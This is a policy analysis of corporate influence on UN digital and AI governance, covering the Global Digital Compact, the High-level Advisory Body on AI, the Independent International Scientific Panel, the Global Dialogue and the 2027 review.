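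The Peoples' Working Group on Multistakeholderism did mention the 2019 partnership in an open letter of 26 March 2024. In the version on the website of the Geneva organisation CETIM, titled *Beware the Corporate Multistakeholder Strategy*, the group wrote that the UN's "regrettable partnership" with the Forum "looks strong" and called the Food Systems Summit one of the partnership's results.

The working group's letter criticised a civil-society conference in Nairobi, which the UN was sponsoring ahead of the Summit of the Future. The conference was meant to form "smart coalitions" of governments, companies, foundations and civil society to carry out reforms from the Pact for the Future. The group objected that the organisers were preparing to implement a text that governments hadn't yet agreed on, without asking those governments, and were giving civil society no way to influence the text.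 That complaint is reasonable, but the group gave no evidence that the Forum had anything to do with the conference. The letter also didn't mention the Compact, and applies to it only because the Compact was going to be part of the Pact.

Even Gleckman, who discussed both documents in 2023, didn't link them directly, and nobody else appears to have done so. One likely reason is that digital campaigners already had their own precedent. They were already suspicious after nearly 20 years of watching governments discuss internet policy with companies while enhanced cooperation made no progress.

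### The engineers' opposite fear

The people who run the internet's technical systems worried that governments would get too much power. In *The Global Digital Compact*, Costerton, Wilson and Curran (2023), who led ICANN and the address registries for the Asia-Pacific region and North America, called the process "a top-down attempt to minimize the role of the technical community". They complained that the UN technology envoy's office had blurred the difference between engineers and civil society, and that engineers would lose their separate place in a scheme with three categories of participant. Even their allies disagreed about how serious this was, and the Internet Governance Project replied that it was "puzzled" by their post.

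A broader protest followed on 1 July 2024, signed by nearly 40 internet specialists, including Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web. It circulated on an ICANN mailing list as *Open Letter from IETF Re: Global Digital Compact* (2024), although the signatories were writing in a personal capacity and not for the IETF, the main internet standards body. They argued that the internet works because it has no centre of control, and that some proposals for the Compact, which they didn't identify, "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". They also complained that governments were negotiating among themselves and that outsiders, including standards bodies, had "only weak ways to participate".

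The Global Digital Justice Forum called the fear of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist". In its rejoinder, the coalition pointed out that the draft committed governments to work with companies, engineers and civil society. It argued that states have a duty to connect people where the market has failed, and that the "bottom-up" internet the engineers defended was an aspiration. Like the engineers, it would have liked "much deeper consultation".

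The coalition was right about the draft, but the engineers had some reason to worry about what critics of the existing system wanted. The coalition's own submission had called for binding international standards on network technologies, and Gurumurthy and Chami had suggested moving the internet's technical governance to the International Telecommunication Union or a new UN body. Those proposals would have centralised internet governance considerably. The coalition could reassure the engineers in 2024 partly because governments had left out its more ambitious ideas.

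### What governments adopted

Governments negotiated and adopted the Compact. Gaballa (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact*, wrote for the Internet Society that outside groups "could not readily access" the successive drafts or take part in many of the informal discussions. This is evidence against companies having had a formal share in the decision, but it doesn't rule out corporate influence. As Gleckman notes, the oldest way for companies to influence the UN is to persuade their home governments to present their views in the talks. Companies can still do this when negotiations are closed, though most campaigners are excluded.

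During the talks, one change to the wording set governments apart from other stakeholders, but another strengthened the commitment to work with them. The first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* listed governments among "all stakeholders" who must work together. In the adopted version, the sentence begins "As governments, we will work". The second revision, *Global Digital Compact rev2*, only gave the various participants "roles and responsibilities", but the adopted text adds that "our cooperation will be multi-stakeholder". Gaballa was disappointed by "diminished language" on the subject, although this addition made the language stronger.

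The Compact's text did not establish the centralised control that critics had feared. Governments agreed that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and did not put a UN body in charge of technical standards. They planned a new UN office for digital matters, but its job is to coordinate the UN's own agencies.

The Southern critics got some of what they wanted on institutions and little on money or binding rules:

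| Demand | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| No new policy body with companies as equals | No Digital Cooperation Forum; the Internet Governance Forum remains a place for "discussion" |
| A mechanism for enhanced cooperation | One reference to it, without a body or a timetable |
| A tax on large digital companies | No tax; governments invite voluntary pledges |
| Binding rules for companies | Non-binding requests |
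| International status for ICANN | Nothing |
| Freedom for countries to set their own rules on data flows | Respect for "applicable legal frameworks", alongside support for data flows "with trust" |
| Labour rights for people who label data for AI | General language on decent work and employment |

Gaballa also objected to the reference to enhanced cooperation, saying the term has no agreed definition. Governments had reaffirmed enhanced cooperation, but after two decades neither side could say what it meant.

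In the Compact, governments "commit" to their own actions but only "call on" companies to act. They make nine specific requests of technology companies and social media platforms, such as giving researchers access to data, labelling AI-generated material and providing ways to report abuse, but the Compact includes no penalties. One principle describes "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" as necessary, but no commitment to break up or tax companies follows from it.

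The critics' warning best fits the governments' request that companies "co-develop industry accountability frameworks, in consultation with Governments and other stakeholders". Companies would write the rules for their own conduct and governments would advise, which reverses the usual roles in multistakeholder consultation. A government can still pass stricter laws at home, and the frameworks are supposed to include reports that outsiders can audit. But companies would write the first draft, and many developing countries lack the staff to write an alternative.

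Companies can also endorse the Compact. Governments asked the Secretary-General to set up a voluntary procedure and publish the endorsements starting in December 2024. Endorsing does not give a company a vote. The text doesn't make endorsement conditional on a company's record or require endorsers to report on their actions, so a company could gain good publicity while doing very little. The 2019 protesters had the same worry about companies using the UN's name, and their demand for conflict-of-interest rules would apply here too.

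In the Compact, governments promised to seek public, private and multilateral funding, and asked one another to put more development aid into digital projects. They emphasized private and philanthropic investment for AI training and capacity in poorer countries. Because the pledges are voluntary, donors can choose which parts of the Compact to fund, and the cheaper or more profitable parts will probably get the most money. A tax would have let governments decide which parts to fund.

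## Whether the warning fits the UN's AI bodies

Governments also used the Compact to announce two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on governing the technology. An advisory group that Guterres convened in October 2023 had recommended both. That group has since finished its work, but it looks more like what the 2019 protesters feared than either new body does.

### The Secretary-General's advisory body

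Guterres chose the members of the High-level Advisory Body on AI himself, after a public call and nominations from governments. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports 39 members from 33 countries, selected from more than 2,000 nominations and serving in a personal capacity.

At least five of the advisory body's 39 members worked for technology companies. ETCentric's *Google, Microsoft, Sony Tapped for UN AI Governance Board* lists Google, Microsoft, Sony, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Mukherjee's *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* names OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, among the executives. Five is a small share, but James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, was one of the two co-chairs, and a chair usually has more say over a report than an ordinary member. The other co-chair, Carme Artigas,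 came from the Spanish government.

The terms of reference, printed in the group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contain no conflict-of-interest rule. They also instruct members to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives in the governance of artificial intelligence", but don't define industry's prerogatives.

AI companies don't appear among the donors. The donors thanked in the final report are 11 governments, the European Union, the organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy of eBay's founder. One project budget, in *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy (OSET), came to $357,581, about 70 per cent of it for travel. Donors to the wider programme would meet the project team every quarter to offer "strategic and technical advice". OSET rated money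 from sources "not aligned with UN values" as a very high risk and planned to screen unknown donors.

They also planned to consult the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body* records that Guterres went to Davos in January 2024 and presented the group's interim report to the press alongside Manyika and Sony's chief technology officer. This comes close to the access that the 2019 letter warned about, although these advisers were speaking on the record to journalists rather than privately. The group's list of nearly 50 consultations in 2024 includes Davos and a visit to Silicon Valley. It classes 15 under Europe and two under Africa.

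The final report does not simply repeat what companies wanted. Its members warned that leaving AI governance to "a few developers, or the countries that host them" would be deeply unfair, and they wanted a global framework for training data that commercial interests couldn't capture. They decided against recommending an international agency with enforcement powers, explaining that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. Later events made that explanation easy to believe, though a critic could see Google's influence in the decision. At least one non-profit also tried to shape the report. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that a plan from their own organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, informed the report's recommendations.

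### The Scientific Panel

Governments had much more control over the next body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that states adopted by consensus, set it up. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 experts for three-year terms, but the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year, the panel summarises existing research in a report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

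More than 2,600 people applied. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, six of the 40 members hold posts at sizeable companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and the Russian bank Sberbank. At least four more run or helped found smaller firms, and another founded Alibaba's cloud business. Most of the rest are academics. The companies' share is about the same as on the advisory body, or slightly higher. But this time neither co-chair comes from a large technology company. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, who had earlier sat on the Internet Governance Forum's Leadership Panel.

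The nationality limit does little to restrain American companies. Four members work for them, but the UN lists these members under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The two members it lists under the United States are university professors. Nationality is also only a rough guide to how well the Global South is represented, since at least five members from Africa, the Caribbean and the Middle East work at universities in the United States, Canada or Switzerland.

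Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so. This is an improvement on the advisory body. However, the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it doesn't stop members from drafting passages that affect their employers. At the appointment debate, Britain urged the panel to publish its working procedures, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine made the only specific conflict-of-interest complaint in that account, about the member from state-owned Sberbank.

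The UN's digital office, its telecommunications agency (the ITU) and UNESCO provide the panel's secretariat. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, UN officials may not review or approve its findings. The panel can't make rules.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

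Anyone, including companies, could apply to help lead the thematic discussions. In a letter to participants, the United Nations (2026) reported 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations. The secretariat did an initial analysis, and the co-chairs then made the selection using criteria such as expertise and geographic balance. The resolution has no conflict-of-interest rule for speakers.

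Published attendance figures for the Global Dialogue vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 1,000 other organisations, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. One figure may count registrations and the other attendance. Neither shows how many participants came from companies. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, civil society was better represented in the earlier written consultation, where it made the largest share of non-governmental submissions.

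The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to fund both the panel and the Dialogue, and requires their contributions to be made public. It specifically suggests paying for people from developing countries to travel to the meetings. A technology company could therefore pay the fares of delegates whose governments are trying to regulate it. Disclosure would at least let others see that, but there is no cap on company contributions and no rule excluding any donor.

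The Dialogue doesn't make binding decisions. It produces a summary by the co-chairs, which feeds into later UN talks.

### Side by side with 2019

| | 2019 framework | UN AI bodies | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | UN leaders invited to Forum events; yearly private meeting | Executives as advisers and panel members; open sessions in Geneva | Close for the advisory body, weaker since |
| Agenda-setting | UN and Forum choose joint work, including on digital standards | A Google executive co-chaired the advisory body; ambassadors choose the Dialogue's topics | Fairly close, then weak |
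| Decision rights | None for companies | None for companies | Close, but this counts against the capture argument |
| Funding | Each side pays its own costs | Mainly governments in 2023–24; companies may give to the newer bodies | Weak at first; unknown for 2026 |

The 2019 framework gave one business organisation privileged access. The panel and the Dialogue are open to many kinds of participant, on terms that governments negotiated, so Gleckman's complaint that member states had no say in 2019 does not apply to them. But companies could still have more influence than other participants.

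That kind of influence is hard to detect. In July, business groups argued in AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that "access to technology alone is not enough" and asked for supportive policies on skills, computing power and data. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also calls for building "capacity, not access alone". But the G77 made much the same point that month, warning that the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology", so the summary's wording can't show whether companies set the agenda.

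### What Southern groups asked for in Geneva

Three days before the Dialogue opened, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* gives their memberships as 45 and 26 organisations. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) has a summary, and CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) has the full text. The two coalitions wanted the Dialogue to commit to:

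- ending "AI extractivism", their term for building AI on the South's cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate talks, under which global commitments would pay for locally led AI in the South
- a moratorium on selling or using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, and a binding treaty on transnational corporations
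- data rules that respect each country's development needs and communities' rights over their own data
- a publicly owned network of computing centres, a "CERN for AI", open to researchers from developing countries.

The coalitions didn't mention the 2019 framework or the World Economic Forum. They used the word "capture" once, in "predatory value capture", to mean that companies take the profits from data and AI, not that they control the UN. They argued that a few American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and that the AI order "lacks legitimacy" as a result. A company with that much economic power doesn't need a seat on a UN panel, so keeping companies off UN bodies would leave most of the problem in place. The coalitions' demands are therefore mostly about ownership, money and law.

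The Dialogue had no power to agree to any of these demands, but unlike the 2019 protesters, who had called for the framework to be scrapped, the coalitions didn't call for the Dialogue to end. Later that month they joined three other coalitions in publishing the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which recommends ways to strengthen future sessions.

In a keynote on the second day, Raman Jit Singh Chima, programme director of the digital-rights network APC, said he felt "a bit uneasy" about treating AI governance as a blank slate while older problems of digital governance remained unsolved. He cited WSIS, the Internet Governance Forum and the UN's science and technology commission as precedents, rather than the 2019 framework (APC, 2026). He said that digital cooperation had succeeded when governments, civil society, engineers, academics, companies and international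 organisations worked together. APC thus treated companies as necessary partners, four days after publishing a statement that accused them of "unbridled impunity". The two positions are compatible but very different in emphasis.

### The case for having companies there

Companies have the leading AI models, much of the data and many of the people who understand both. A panel without anyone from industry would rely more on published research, which can be months behind what developers know. In its final report, the advisory body also cited civil aviation, where experts from industry and government write safety standards together. These standards let a plane fly from New York to Geneva without a new safety audit on landing.

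The critics answer that companies' expertise justifies asking them for evidence, but not giving them an equal say. They also want to reduce dependence on the companies, which is the purpose of the public computing network. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), its written submission to the Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to consider public incentives, licensing conditions on data and AI, and community control of data.

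The aviation example supports the critics more than the advisory body may have intended. Countries enforce aviation standards by restricting access to their markets, so airlines have to comply no matter who helped draft them. The UN's AI bodies can't inspect models or demand documents, so beyond public information they learn only what companies choose to share. Seats for industry make more sense when a public authority can also compel answers, and at present only national governments and the European Union can do that.

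### Powerful states and a weak UN

Companies may not be the main limit on the Global South's influence. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", even though employees of four large American technology companies sit on the panel.

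Other governments are building their own arrangements. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, lists a cooperation organisation that China and 28 other members founded in Shanghai in July 2026, an American-led effort on AI supply chains, and older schemes run by the G7 and the OECD. Each chooses its own members, so a country with little to trade may have no say. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) objected to decisions by "a handful of large economies".

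Developing countries disagree among themselves too. According to EJIL: Talk!, the G77's statement in Geneva didn't mention human rights, while Uruguay's own statement did. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. Disagreement among nearly 170 governments could produce a weak result without any corporate lobbying.

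The public evidence suggests that these bodies are weak more because of states than because of companies, but the two causes overlap. As Lean (2026) points out in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, the American government promotes deregulation to keep the country's lead in AI. Many American AI companies benefit from this policy, and some may have lobbied for it in Washington. Rules on who may sit on a UN panel wouldn't affect such lobbying.

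### The 2027 review

Governments will review the Compact during the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027. Under the 2025 resolution, they may also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The review is the obvious opportunity to publish members' disclosures or limit corporate donations. Before then, the Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review.

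The review's scope is still open. Schoemaker, who works at the UN's university, says the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-facilitators to run the process. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. A wide one would also examine the Chinese, American and G7 arrangements, in a forum where every country has a seat. Developing countries have more to gain from a wide review, because they have no say in groups they don't belong to. They would still need staff who can follow technical talks, and money to send them. Without that help, a wider agenda could favour the governments and companies that have large policy teams.

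Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor won't control the review's scope, which Schoemaker warns may be settled before the handover on 1 January, but will inherit a proposed $3 billion Global Fund for AI and a training network with centres in more than 20 countries. The advisory body's travel budget was trivial compared with the fund, which matters most to the argument about corporate influence because its donors could affect which countries get computing power and on what conditions.

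A new Secretary-General could write conflict-of-interest rules for the fund before accepting company money, and could ask member states to approve partnership agreements, as Gleckman suggests. The UN could also withdraw from the 2019 framework, or publish the records of its yearly leadership meetings, without waiting for the review.
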